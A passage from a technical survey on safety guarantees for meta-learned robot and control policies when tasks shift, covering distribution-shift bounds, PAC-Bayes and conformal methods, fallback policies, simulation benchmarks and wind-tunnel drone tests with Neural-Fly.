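A designer can also train for the worst task instead of the average one. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) modifies MAML to minimize the largest loss on any training task. Its guarantee extends to every new task whose distribution is a mixture of the training tasks' distributions. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its parts, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The guarantee also includes a sampling error that shrinks as the number of examples of each task grows.

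The theorem covers mixtures of the training tasks, but not tasks that lie between them. If the robot has trained on floors with friction 0.3 and 0.9, the theorem covers a building where half the floors are of each kind, but not a floor with friction 0.6. Averaging the slip rates of two floors doesn't give a mixture either. On an equal mixture of floors with slip rates of 5% and 50%, the foot slips on both of the first two steps with probability 12.6%, compared with 7.6% on a floor with the average slip rate of 27.5%. Fallah and colleagues' bound allows for this difference through its term for the distance to each training task, which is why 2D was 0.18 in the example and not zero.

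Collins and colleagues also tested their method on tasks outside the theorem. They trained a network to fit sine waves, using 95 classes of low-amplitude waves and five of very high-amplitude waves, then tested it on the whole range. With five data points per wave, the average error on the worst class fell from 3.89 under ordinary MAML to 2.82, while the mean error rose slightly from 1.02 to 1.09. In a test on unfamiliar alphabets, where the network had to tell apart 20 characters after seeing one example of each, accuracy on the worst alphabet rose from 49.7% to 58.4%. Both results are encouraging, but the theorem does not explain the improvement, because most of the new waves and all of the new alphabets fell outside the mixtures of training tasks. The worst-case figures are also averages within a class or alphabet, so they can hide bad individual cases.

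### When the mix of tasks changes

For safety, a simpler argument covers any learning method. Suppose the chance of an unsafe outcome is at most δ when tasks come from the training distribution. If the robot and its adaptation procedure stay the same and only the distribution of tasks changes, then the chance of an unsafe outcome is at most

δ + TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of tasks. This follows from a fact that Fallah and colleagues also use. If a quantity lies between 0 and 1, its averages under two distributions differ by at most their total variation distance. Here the quantity is the chance of an unsafe outcome on each task.

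If no task becomes more than w times as likely as in training, another limit applies:

wδ.

The number w plays the same role, for the same reason, as the factor C in the regret bound for transformers.

Suppose 10% of training floors are oily and the new building has 40%. Then TV is 0.3 and w is 4. If δ is 0.05, the two limits are 0.35 and 0.20, and the smaller one applies. A robot that is unsafe on half of the oily floors and none of the dry ones goes from 5% to 20%, exactly the smaller limit. A robot could reach 35% only if the floors on which it fails became seven times as common, but oily floors become only four times as common.

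| Limit after the change | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| TV = 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.3001 |
| w = 4 | 0.20 | 0.0004 |

The total variation limit is of little use for rare failures, because even a small distance can exceed the failure rate achieved in training. A limit on w keeps the bound low, but the designer has to know that nothing in the new building is much more common than it was in training.

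The same rule applies to Ni and Kamgarpour's theorem. With the values that gave 93% confidence earlier, the theorem allows a failure probability of about 6.7%. In the building with 40% oily floors, the allowed failure probability rises to 27%, so the confidence drops to 73%.

A designer can also use the factor w to choose a training objective. When w = 4, the new distribution can at worst consist entirely of the hardest quarter of the training tasks, and a designer can prepare for this by minimizing the average loss on that quarter. This is a form of distributionally robust training, less extreme than Collins and colleagues' method, which can put all the weight on a single task. It protects only against changes in how common the training tasks are, not against entirely new tasks.

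### Distributions that do not overlap

If the new tasks have no overlap with the training tasks, TV is 1 and w is infinite, so neither limit rules out the robot failing every time. The same is true of the building where every floor has friction 0.399, even though the robot would probably walk there almost as well as at 0.4.

The two rules also give no guarantee when the operator knows exactly which floor comes next, however ordinary that floor is. For example, a floor with friction 0.7 is in the middle of the training range, but a distribution that contains only this floor is at distance 1 from one spread evenly over the whole range, because any single value has probability zero in training.

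A transport distance avoids this problem by measuring how far the tasks have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the chance of a fall changes by at most 0.02 when friction changes by 0.01. If every floor in the new building is 0.01 more slippery than its counterpart in training, the overall chance of a fall rises by at most 0.02. But the designer has to justify assuming that the chance of a fall changes gradually with friction. A foot that grips above a certain friction and slides below it may violate this assumption near that threshold, where the guarantee matters most.

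### A safe radius around a training task

Ni and Kamgarpour's constant L provides a limit of this kind for expected constraint scores. Since any policy's score changes by at most L times the distance between two tasks, a policy with margin ξ on a training task remains feasible on every task within a distance of

ξ/L.

For γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, this safe radius is 1/190, or about 0.0053. If the starting conditions can differ too, the radius shrinks to about 0.0048. The result needs no assumption about where the new task came from, so it can apply to a floor outside the training distribution.

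The radius is very small. To cover an increase in the slip rate from 5% to 10%, the policy would need a margin of 9.5, but the highest possible total score is 10. With γ = 0.99, the radius shrinks to about 0.00005.

Small physical differences can also produce a large distance, because the distance uses total variation to compare what happens after each action. Suppose a foot lands with a Gaussian random error whose standard deviation is 1 cm. Shifting the average landing point by 0.13 mm produces a distance equal to the radius, 0.0053. In a simulator without randomness, a shift of any size puts the two tasks at distance 1, because the foot never lands in exactly the same place in both.

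The calculation assumes the worst case, because L allows for a difference that occurs at every step and affects everything afterwards. A real difference may matter in only a few states. A designer who tests the policy in simulators with altered friction will probably find that it stays safe at much larger differences than the calculation allows, but these tests cover only the alterations the designer thought to make.

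### What happens when every candidate fails

The safe radius applies to a fixed policy. Ni and Kamgarpour's adaptation procedure also mixes in candidate policies, and their theorem covers it only for tasks from the training distribution. However, their safety proof uses that distribution only to show that the fixed safe policy is feasible. Each later increase in a candidate's weight relies on data from the new floor. The proof therefore seems to extend to an unfamiliar floor if the safe policy is feasible there, in which case the mixtures should also be feasible with high probability. The robot may still perform poorly if none of the candidates suits the floor.

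In that case, the procedure may reject all the candidates. The published pseudocode does not cover this outcome, since its next step is to choose the remaining candidate with the highest predicted reward. The natural solution is to keep running the safe policy, but that policy's own margin is in doubt on a floor unlike all the reference tasks. An empty list is evidence of such a floor, because at least one candidate would very probably have survived on a floor close to a reference task.

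The warning can also come only after many unsafe episodes. Suppose the safe policy has a predicted score of 1 but an actual score of −1 on the new floor, so it violates the constraint from the first episode. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.00065, δ = 0.001 and 10 million planned episodes, the constraint test needs about 1,400 episodes, all run with the safe policy, to reject the first candidate. The procedure then starts a new average for the next candidate. If 100 candidates share the same prediction for the safe policy, and the rewards don't lead to earlier rejections, the robot goes through about 140,000 unsafe episodes before the list is empty.

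A separate test of the safe policy, with no data discarded, would detect the problem after about 1,400 episodes. This is much faster, but still far too slow if a violation means a fall.

### What an operator can check beforehand

To use these bounds, an operator must first measure the distances in them. One new floor isn't enough to estimate the distance between two distributions of floors, because a single draw shows almost nothing about how common such floors are. The factor w is particularly hard to estimate because it depends on rare tasks. If the simulator produced ice on one floor in 10,000, the operator has to know whether the new building has ice on one floor in 1,000 or on none.

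Measuring the distance between two tasks requires interaction with the new one. Ni and Kamgarpour's distance covers every state and action, including dangerous ones. In simulation they can try any action in any state, and they cite *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on safe transfer from simulation to reality, for the accuracy of estimates from such samples. On the real floor, they assume only that the robot can run a policy and record what happens, so it has to run at full speed to measure how often its feet slip at that speed. Estimating even one slip rate of around 5% to within the safe radius takes about 6,600 attempts at 95% confidence.

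It is often easier to measure the failure rate itself. If a robot fails with probability p, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when p is larger than about

3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. This calculation doesn't require a distance between the new task and the training tasks, or any assumption about training, but the trials must represent actual use. For a robot that adapts, each trial must use a new floor from the buildings where it will work, and the robot must start from its initialization and go through the whole adaptation. Three hundred walks on the same floor are evidence about that floor only, and if the robot has already adapted, they don't test the dangerous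 early phase. The operator also has to accept the risk of failure in every trial.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for robot policies

Simulated trials are much cheaper than trials on physical robots, and PAC-Bayes bounds turn their results into guarantees for new environments from the same distribution. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2021) applies these bounds to robots by treating each training environment as one data point. The designer chooses a distribution P over policies before seeing the training environments, then uses those environments to find a better distribution Q. In each new environment, the robot draws a policy from Q.

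If costs lie between 0 and 1, a standard version of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments. The expected cost in a new environment is at most

(average training cost) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ).

When the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the bound is an upper limit on the probability of a collision. Suppose the robot collides in 5% of its training runs, KL(Q‖P) is 20 and δ is 0.01. The limit is 17% with 1,000 environments and 8.9% with 10,000.

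The designer can calculate the bound before deployment. It does not need convex losses, so it can apply to neural networks as long as training doesn't move Q too far from P. For a policy that adapts, each data point has to be a complete adaptation to one environment. Jose and Simeone note that existing PAC-Bayes bounds for meta-learning don't explicitly include the similarity between tasks. The guarantee is still an average over environments, and the designer still has to add TV or multiply by w after a change of distribution. In the building with 40% oily floors, the 8.9% becomes 36%.

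### Detecting a shift from failures

A violated bound can reveal a shift in the task distribution. Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2021), in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, compare a robot's performance in new environments with its PAC-Bayes guarantee. Suppose the guarantee limits the failure rate to 10% and the robot fails in five of ten new environments. If the guarantee still applied, the probability of five or more failures would be at most about 0.16%, so the operator has good reason to think the distribution has changed.

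This test detects only changes that make performance worse. It raises no alarm if the walls are a new colour but the robot walks as well as before. A detector that looks for unusual camera images might raise an alarm in that case, and might miss a thin film of oil on the floor.

However, the lack of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. With ten trials and a false alarm rate of at most 5%, the test raises an alarm only after four failures. If the true failure rate has doubled to 20%, it misses the change 88% of the time. The test can get more information from each trial by using a graded cost, such as how close the robot came to an obstacle. But if the only measurable cost is a fall, the robot has to fall several times before the test raises an alarm.

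### Conformal thresholds under shift

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for the next task without a model of the tasks. An operator could let the robot adapt to 99 calibration floors and record its largest tilt on each. If the next floor comes from the same distribution, then with probability at least 95%, the robot's largest tilt there will not exceed the 95th smallest recorded value. This is because each of the 100 floors is equally likely to have any given rank when they are ordered by largest tilt, so the new floor is among the top five at most 5% of the time.

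The method sets the threshold from the data, so the threshold may not be safe. If the robot falls at a tilt of 30 degrees and the 95th value is 35, the operator has an accurate prediction but no evidence that the robot is safe. The 95% figure is also only an average over floors and calibration sets.

The change-of-distribution rule applies here too. In the building with 40% oily floors, the 95% falls to 80% in the worst case. If the operator knows the new mix, a weighted version of the method can restore the 95%. It weights each calibration floor by the ratio of its type's new frequency to its old one, so oily floors get a weight of 4 and dry floors a weight of two-thirds. With ten oily floors among the 99, the result is about as precise as one from 49 equally weighted floors. Weighting cannot help if the calibration set contains no oily floors.

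Adaptive versions don't need to know how the distribution changed. They make the threshold more cautious after each wrong prediction and relax it slightly after each correct one. Over a long sequence, the error rate approaches the target even if the environment changes arbitrarily. Like a regret bound, this guarantee limits only an average, so errors can cluster just after a change. It also requires the robot to find out whether each prediction was wrong.

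### Falling back to a safe policy

A detector improves safety only if the robot has something safe to do after the alarm. Suppose the adapting policy is dangerous on 10% of floors, the alarm comes in time on 90% of those, and the fallback policy then works in 95% of cases. The overall chance of an unsafe outcome is

10% × (10% + 90% × 5%) = 1.45%.

These rates can all change together in a new building. If 20% of the floors are dangerous and the alarm comes in time on only half of them, the result is 10.5% even if the fallback is as reliable as before.

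The fallback must also work from whatever state the robot is in when the alarm goes off. Ni and Kamgarpour's procedure never changes policy within an episode, so its proof does not cover a switch partway through one. A policy that is safe when the robot starts from standing may be unable to recover a robot that is already sliding. To certify the switch, a designer would have to show that the fallback is safe from every state in which the alarm might go off, including on the unfamiliar floors that trigger it.

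## Simulation experiments on unfamiliar tasks

The bounds for new tasks allow only tiny differences between tasks, but an algorithm may cope with much larger ones in practice. Simulation can test this without the damage a real fall could cause. The experiments that accompany the safety proofs are encouraging, but their test tasks mostly come from the same range as the training tasks. The published plots also don't show regret or violations as a function of the distance in the theorem.

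### What counts as an unseen task

Researchers usually call a task unseen if it did not occur in training, a label that covers very different situations. Suppose a robot has trained on friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.2. A floor with friction 0.73 may be new, but the robot has practised on floors slightly more and slightly less slippery. A floor with friction 0.3 is outside the range, so the robot has to extrapolate. A staircase belongs to a new family of tasks, because no change in friction turns a floor into a staircase, and climbing may require a skill that the robot never practised.

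Kumar and colleagues' simulated test extrapolated only mildly, using a slightly wider friction range than in training. Collins and colleagues' experiment used unfamiliar alphabets, which came closer to a new task family, although the network still had to tell characters apart. Neither experiment tested a safety constraint during adaptation.

### Lakes, pendulums and running robots

Khattar and colleagues tested their meta-learner in four simulated environments. All the methods they compared adapt to a new task with the same algorithm, CRPO, which increases the reward while the policy is within its cost limits and otherwise reduces one of the costs that is over its limit. The baselines start from a random policy, the policy learned on one earlier task, or an average of earlier policies. They ran each method ten times on the test task.

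The simplest environment is Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The meta-learner received ten maps. In the high-similarity setting, nine of them differed from the first by a single tile. In the low-similarity setting, Khattar and colleagues generated the maps at random, and each tile was frozen with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent then had eight adaptation steps of five episodes each on the test map.

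The meta-learner also averages earlier policies, but it gives each one more weight in the states it visited often. Suppose one policy visited a tile 90 times and learned to always turn right there, while another visited it ten times and still picks each of the four directions equally often. A plain average of the two turns right 62.5% of the time, and the weighted average does so 92.5% of the time. On the dissimilar maps, the weighted method reached higher rewards and lower costs sooner than the baselines, and the plain average did poorly. But the weighted method also adapts its step size from task to task, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the initialization.

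On the similar maps, starting from the policy for an earlier task worked about as well as a more careful initialization. This fits the lower bound of Khodak and colleagues, which implies that careful initialization can improve on this simpler method by only a constant factor.

The cost limit in Frozen Lake is 0.3 and a fall has a cost of 1. If a fall ends the episode, as in the standard game, a policy that falls in 30% of episodes satisfies the constraint. Some maps may also have been impossible to solve. When each tile is frozen with probability 0.3, at most about 6% of random maps have a route to the goal, and Khattar and colleagues do not say whether they discarded the others.

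In the other three environments, the tasks differ in physical properties or goals:

- Acrobot is a pendulum with two links that the agent must swing up to a certain height, with a cost whenever a link swings in a prohibited direction. The 50 tasks had different masses, centres of gravity and cost limits. The random changes had a variance of 0.1 in the high-similarity setting and 0.3 in the low-similarity one.
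- Half-Cheetah is a two-dimensional running robot that must match a target speed while keeping its head near a given height. The 100 training speeds lay between 0.35 and 0.65 m/s in one setting and between 0 and 1 m/s in the other.
- Humanoid is a walking robot with limits on the angles of its arms. The 250 tasks had different walking directions, but the paper prints the same range, from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right, for both settings. One of the two is presumably a misprint.

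The results resemble those on Frozen Lake. In the low-similarity settings of Acrobot and Half-Cheetah, the new method quickly reached high rewards without breaking the limits. A policy from one earlier task also reached high rewards but broke the limits. Simple averaging did badly on Half-Cheetah and Humanoid even when the tasks were similar. Khattar and colleagues attribute this to interference between policies with very different parameters, the problem with averaging neural networks described earlier.

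The paper refers to its appendix for details of distribution shift, but the appendix compares a narrow distribution of tasks with a wide one. The meta-learner trained separately for each setting, and the paper describes no test speeds from outside the training range. Training the Half-Cheetah robot on the narrow range of speeds and testing it on the wide one would have tested shift, because 70% of the test speeds would have been outside the training range.

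### A gridworld with varying noise

Ni and Kamgarpour tested their method of mixing a safe policy with candidate policies on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent must reach a goal while spending little time in unsafe cells. The tasks differ only in how often a random move replaces the intended one. This noise level comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.3, cut off at 0 and 0.5. The best route is a shortcut between the unsafe cells when noise is low, but follows the edge of the grid when noise is high.

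Ni and Kamgarpour compared their algorithm with Xu and Zhu's safe adaptation method and with two methods that explore safely but do not train on other tasks. All four started from the same safe policy, and each of the ten runs used a newly drawn noise level. Ni and Kamgarpour report that all four methods explored safely. Their algorithm had about half the regret of the best baseline, which is good evidence that prior training helps when the new task comes from the training distribution.

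"Safe" again refers to expected cost. A step in an unsafe cell costs 10, discounted by 0.9 for each earlier step, and the limit on expected total cost is 1.5. A single step in an unsafe cell after five moves has a discounted cost of 5.9, so a policy could do this in one episode out of four and still satisfy the constraint.

Ni and Kamgarpour used the optimal policy for a noise level of 0.5 as their safe policy, because 0.5 was the highest level they simulated and a policy that is safe there is safe at all the lower levels. That policy may have used up the whole cost allowance at 0.5, leaving no safety margin, and would then probably break the limit at 0.55. The simulations did not test this because they stopped at 0.5, but testing it would take only a small change to the simulator.

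### The worst test task

Xu and Zhu plot the highest cost on any test task, because an average over tasks can hide a violation on one of them. This matches their theorem, which limits the violation on every task.

Xu and Zhu test their method in three locomotion environments (Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper) and three collision-avoidance environments, in which a simulated car or point-shaped robot must move without hitting obstacles or leaving a safe area. They plot average reward and maximum cost for up to 15 adaptation steps. The baselines include two methods that build on existing constrained algorithms and a version of MAML that subtracts a penalty for cost. Xu and Zhu report better rewards and strict compliance with the constraints, with up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing. In the gridworld described above, their method also remained safe, but its regret was at least about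 twice that of Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm.

The maximum cost across tested tasks is more informative when more tasks are tested. If the costs on 20 randomly drawn tasks all stay below the limit, up to 14% of tasks in the distribution could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to tasks from another distribution.

### Restoring power after an outage

*Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* tests a meta-learned controller on a simulated network with 15 critical loads, such as hospitals. The network is cut off from the main grid and relies on solar and wind power, a battery and a small gas turbine. The controller decides which loads to supply every five minutes for six hours. The study's regret bound shrinks as tasks become more alike and as training on each task gets longer.

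The study used 60 tasks with different electricity demands, 32 for training, and drew the test tasks from the rest, so an unseen task is mainly a new pattern of demand on the same network. It compared the meta-learned controller with MAML and with model predictive control, a standard method that replans at each step using the latest forecasts. Over 15 test scenarios, the average interruption was 135 minutes with the meta-learned controller, 185 minutes with model predictive control, and 204 minutes with MAML. The meta-learned controller restored 96% of the load on average, compared with 82% for model predictive control and 44% for MAML.

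Results were weaker at the start of adaptation. For six test tasks, the study lists the reward each controller earned at the start minus the reward earned by one trained from scratch. A negative number means prior training made the start worse.

| Test task | Meta-learned controller | Policy from the previous task | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 9.95 | −532.22 | 0.84 |
| 35 | 1.63 | 1.30 | −4.99 |
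| 36 | 279.37 | −253.81 | −2.15 |
| 37 | −69.23 | −321.31 | 698.75 |
| 38 | 5.43 | 2.65 | −11.86 |
| 39 | 4.60 | 2.23 | −4.15 |
| Mean | 38.6 | −183.5 | 112.7 |

The accompanying text says that the meta-learned controller did better "in all cases", but it started worse on task 37. The means, which are not in the original table, are even more misleading. MAML has the highest mean of the three because of one task, although on four of the six tasks it started worse than a controller with no prior training.

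Voltage violations may explain the large numbers. The reward formula squares the amount by which a voltage is outside its limits and multiplies it by 100 million. A violation of 0.1% of the nominal voltage at one point in the network therefore subtracts 100 points in a single five-minute step. Good controllers scored a total of only about 19 points in the study's tests with wind and solar forecasts, so a deficit of 69 points is more likely to come from penalties than from slow restoration. If so, the meta-learned controller broke voltage limits at the start of task 37, and the table combines those violations with ordinary losses of reward. After adaptation, the meta-learned controller scored higher on all six tasks than the one trained from scratch.

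Two other tests in the study do not measure performance under distribution shift, although they appear to. One increases the error in the wind and solar forecasts from 0% to 25%. With forecasts two hours ahead, the reward fell from 18.95 to 16.64 for a learned controller and from 19.98 to 12.86 for model predictive control. However, a separate controller was trained for each level of error, so none was tested on worse forecasts than those used in its training. These controllers also did not use meta-learning.

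The other test uses a larger network with 20 critical loads, for which the researchers trained a new policy. A policy from the small network takes 114 inputs and produces 20 outputs, but the larger network needs 121 inputs and 29 outputs, so the policy could not run there without modification. A new family of tasks can therefore rule out direct transfer, in which case there is no regret to measure.

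### Measured performance and distance

The plots in these studies show how performance improves during learning. They don't show how regret depends on distance, which would require repeating the whole adaptation at several distances and plotting the regret at each.

| Study | Distance or similarity in the theorem | What the plots show |
|---|---|---|
| Khattar and colleagues | Average KL divergence from the best common initialization | Reward and cost during adaptation, in two settings |
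| Ni and Kamgarpour | Largest difference between two tasks, and the covering number | Regret and constraint values by iteration |
| Xu and Zhu | How widely the tasks differ | Average reward and maximum cost by adaptation step |
| *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* | Average KL divergence from the best common initialization | Reward by episode |

Khattar and colleagues come closest by comparing a high-similarity setting with a low-similarity one. They don't report similarity values for the two settings, although their algorithm estimates the necessary KL divergences after every task. They also plot results on one test task, while their theorem concerns the average over the whole sequence.

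The Half-Cheetah experiment could have tested a rough prediction about the effect of widening the range of target speeds. The wide range is 3.3 times as broad as the narrow one. If the best policies are Gaussian distributions over actions whose means change in proportion to the target speed, the average KL divergence is about 11 times as large in the wide setting. After many tasks, Khattar and colleagues' bound on the average lost reward and constraint violation is proportional to the square root of this divergence, so it would be about 3.3 times as high. Results that disagreed with this prediction would show that the predicted dependence does not carry over to neural networks, but they would not refute the theorem, which covers only policies with a separate parameter for every state and action.

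The bound is also easy to evaluate for Frozen Lake, which has 16 states and 4 actions. After M adaptation steps with the best step size, Khattar and colleagues' single-task bound on both the lost reward and the violation is

2√( 8 · KL · 64 / (M(1 − γ)³) ),

for rewards and costs between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the initialization already takes the optimal action 90% of the time in every state, so that the KL divergence is 0.105. After the eight steps of the experiment, the bound is 164, while the largest possible total is 10. It falls below 10 only after about 2,200 steps and takes about 2.4 million to reach 0.3. For the bound to be informative after eight steps, the initialization would have to take the optimal action 99.96% of the time. The method's success on Frozen Lake therefore owes nothing to the guarantee.

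Ni and Kamgarpour's experiment gives a similar result. If a random move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, two gridworlds whose noise levels differ by 0.1 are 0.075 apart by the theorem's distance. After scaling, the cost limit of 1.5 leaves a safety margin of at most 0.15. The theorem then requires every new task to have a noise level within about 0.00013 of a reference task. This takes about 760 reference tasks if the printed spread of 0.03 is a standard deviation, and about 1,900 if it is a variance. Even with 760 reference tasks, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term of the regret bound exceeds the largest possible regret for the first 3.4 million episodes.

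This gridworld would be good for testing the theory because the tasks differ only in one number, which the researcher controls. Doubling the spread of the noise levels roughly doubles the covering number (as long as the cut-offs hardly matter), so the first term of the bound rises by about 41%. Ni and Kamgarpour could have repeated the experiment with several spreads and compared the measured regret with this prediction. To study shift, they could have kept the trained policies and moved the test noise level beyond 0.5 in small steps.

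For the power network, the part of the bound that depends on task similarity is

6(d + 4) · L_F · D/√n,

where d is the number of policy parameters, L_F measures how sharply performance can change with them, D is the average KL divergence and n is the number of training iterations on each task. A linear policy with 114 inputs and 20 outputs has 2,300 parameters. If L_F is 1 and D is 0.1, this part of the bound takes about 1.9 million iterations to fall to 1. The actual controller needed only two to four episodes to adapt to a new task.

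The experiments by Jose and Simeone and by Simchowitz and colleagues, described earlier, provide some indirect evidence that performance depends on distance, but neither involved safety constraints.

### What ten runs show about rare violations

Suppose a method has a 1% chance of a violation in each run, and a violation costs 100, so the true average cost is 1. In ten runs, there is a 90% chance of no violations, in which case a plot shows an average cost of 0 with a zero-width error band. If one violation occurs, the average is 10, ten times the true value.

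Ten runs are also too few to compare methods. If one method has a 1% chance of a violation per run and another has 5%, there is a 54% chance that ten runs of each will produce no violations at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 280 runs of each method.

Using a new task for each run can also reveal failures that repeated runs on one task would miss. Suppose a method always fails on 5% of tasks and never fails on the others. Ten runs on ten different tasks have about a 40% chance of revealing the problem. Ten runs on one task have a 5% chance, because the other nine runs only repeat the first result. More random seeds reduce the uncertainty about training on that task but provide no information about other tasks.

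By this standard, Ni and Kamgarpour's ten runs are more informative than ten runs on a single task, because each run used a newly drawn noise level. Ten runs without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. In the Frozen Lake experiment, each method had 400 adaptation episodes, all on the test map, so the results don't show how often the method would fail on other maps.

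To show that violations occur on fewer than 1% of tasks at a given distance from training, a researcher needs about 300 complete adaptations without a violation, each on a different task at that distance. Testing ten distances would take about 3,000 adaptations. This is feasible in a simulator as small as the gridworld, and the resulting curve would show where safety begins to fail. The curve would apply only to the property the researcher varied, so a robot tested on increasingly slippery floors might still fail under a heavier load.

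## Hardware tests and the requirements of regulators

An adaptive controller adjusts its model of a machine while the machine is running. Researchers have combined this old engineering method with meta-learning, and for drones the combination is supported by both proofs and real flights. The proofs are stronger than those for general neural-network policies because engineers already know most of a drone's physics. Regulators may want other evidence. For instance, the US regulator of medical devices asks mainly for tests against criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance.

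### Predicting an unknown force

Shi, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, study a machine that works in one environment after another, such as a drone that keeps meeting new winds. If x is the machine's current state, its next state is

f₀(x) + B(x)u − f(x, c) + w.

The designer knows f₀ and B, which describe the machine and its motors. The control command is u, and w is a disturbance no larger than W. The force f is unknown and depends on a hidden condition c, such as the wind.

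At each step, the controller predicts the force f and chooses a command that cancels the predicted force. The machine's movement can then be used to measure the true force, apart from w. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and measured forces, which is also the squared size of the force that remains after the cancellation.

Shi and colleagues assume that the machine recovers from pushes. A push of size 1 displaces it by at most γ after one step, γρ after two steps and so on, where ρ is below 1, so the displacements add up to at most γ/(1 − ρ). This turns a regret bound into a bound on the average control error, the machine's average distance from its target:

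average control error ≤ (γ/(1 − ρ)) · √(W² + average regret per step).

The comparator is a controller that has the exact formula for the force. Its average error is at most γW/(1 − ρ), or 0.1 for γ = 1, ρ = 0.9 and W = 0.01, so low regret here means good control. The bound also avoids the usual difficulty that one mistake changes all later losses, because the correct formula predicts the force in any state, including states reached by mistake.

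In the simplest version, the force is the sum of a part that is the same everywhere and a part that varies between environments. The meta-learner updates its estimate of the shared part after each environment, and the controller updates the other part at every step. After T environments of m steps each, the average regret per step is at most

3(S/√T + E/√m),

where S reflects the size of the shared part and E the size of the part that varies. An ordinary adaptive controller gains nothing from earlier environments, and its bound is at least 3(S + E)/√m. With S = 100, E = 1, m = 100 and T = 10,000, meta-learning reduces the bound from about 30 to 3.3.

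However, if W is negligible, the bound on control error falls only with the fourth root of T and m, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many environments and 10,000 times as many steps in each.

Like task-averaged regret, this average can hide one bad environment, but the recovery assumption also limits the error at every step. If the learner keeps its parameters within known ranges, the remaining push can't exceed some maximum V, and a machine that starts on target never strays more than γV/(1 − ρ) from it. This limit holds from the first step in the first environment, but it is crude. For V = 1 it is 10, a hundred times the error of the ideal controller.

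### Why the environments must vary

The wind's force on a drone depends on the drone's tilt and motor speeds, so a simple sum describes it poorly. Shi and colleagues also analyse a model in which the shared parameters multiply the wind's parameters. The proof for this model requires someone to measure the wind at the end of each environment.

For this model, they prove a faster rate if the environments are diverse enough to keep adding information about every shared parameter. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the data must grow in proportion to the number of environments. A drone that meets only headwinds fails this condition, however many it meets, because it learns nothing about how crosswinds act on it. The drone's movements matter too, since hovering reveals little about the forces in a fast turn.

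With enough variety, the part of the regret that depends on T falls like 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/√T. Reducing its contribution to the control error tenfold then takes about 100 times as many environments, instead of 10,000 times as many.

Many of the earlier bounds improve as tasks become more alike, but here the tasks only have to share a formula, and repeating the same environment helps little. If the formula is correct and the shared parameters are accurate, the model also works in winds stronger than any in training. A regret bound can't establish whether the formula is still correct in such winds, because that depends on aerodynamics.

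Shi and colleagues tested their method only in simulation. On a pendulum in wind that changed every two seconds, the average control error was 0.311 with an ordinary adaptive controller, 0.034 with a controller given the true force, and 0.093 with a meta-learned neural network, which the theorems do not cover.

### Flying in twice the training wind

*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar design on a real drone. A small neural network turns the drone's speed, tilt and motor commands into four numbers. The predicted force in each of three directions is a weighted sum of these numbers, with 12 weights in total. The network stays fixed during flight, while the controller updates the weights 50 times a second.

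The training data came from 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds between 0 and 6.1 m/s. Because a drone tilts into the wind, the network could have learned to recognize each training wind from the tilt, which would have made it unreliable in other winds. O'Connell and colleagues therefore trained a second network to identify the wind from the first network's four outputs, and penalized the first network whenever the second could do so easily. The penalty pushes the information about the wind into the 12 weights, which can adapt.

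In the main test, the drone flew a figure of eight 2.5 m wide in a wind tunnel, completing six laps in each wind. The strongest wind, 12.1 m/s, was about twice the strongest wind in training. In one test, the wind varied between 6.1 and 10.9 m/s. The table gives the mean distance from the planned path in centimetres.

| Controller | 0 m/s | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
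| Nonlinear controller with slow correction | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI, which estimates the force from recent motion | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly without the learned network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

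Neural-Fly had the lowest error in every wind, including those outside its training range. This is good evidence that a meta-learned model can extrapolate on real hardware. The version trained on a smaller drone with a different shape did almost as well.

The learned network helped less in stronger steady winds. It reduced the error by 42% in still air, 35% at 4.2 m/s and 22% at 12.1 m/s, compared with the same controller without the network. O'Connell and colleagues report an average improvement of 35% over INDI, but the improvement at 12.1 m/s was only 14%.

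The test closest to a safety test took place inside the training range. An 85 cm wide drone flew through 110 cm wide gates in a wind of about 3 m/s, with a minimum clearance of about 10 cm. In the figure-of-eight test, in a 12.1 m/s wind, its root-mean-square error was 9.4 cm. An error that large would leave the drone little room to spare at the gates, although only the part of the error towards a gate's edge matters and the two flight paths differed.

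### A proof of stability

O'Connell and colleagues prove that the drone's distance from its path shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the highest value during the flight of

C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖ȧ‖).

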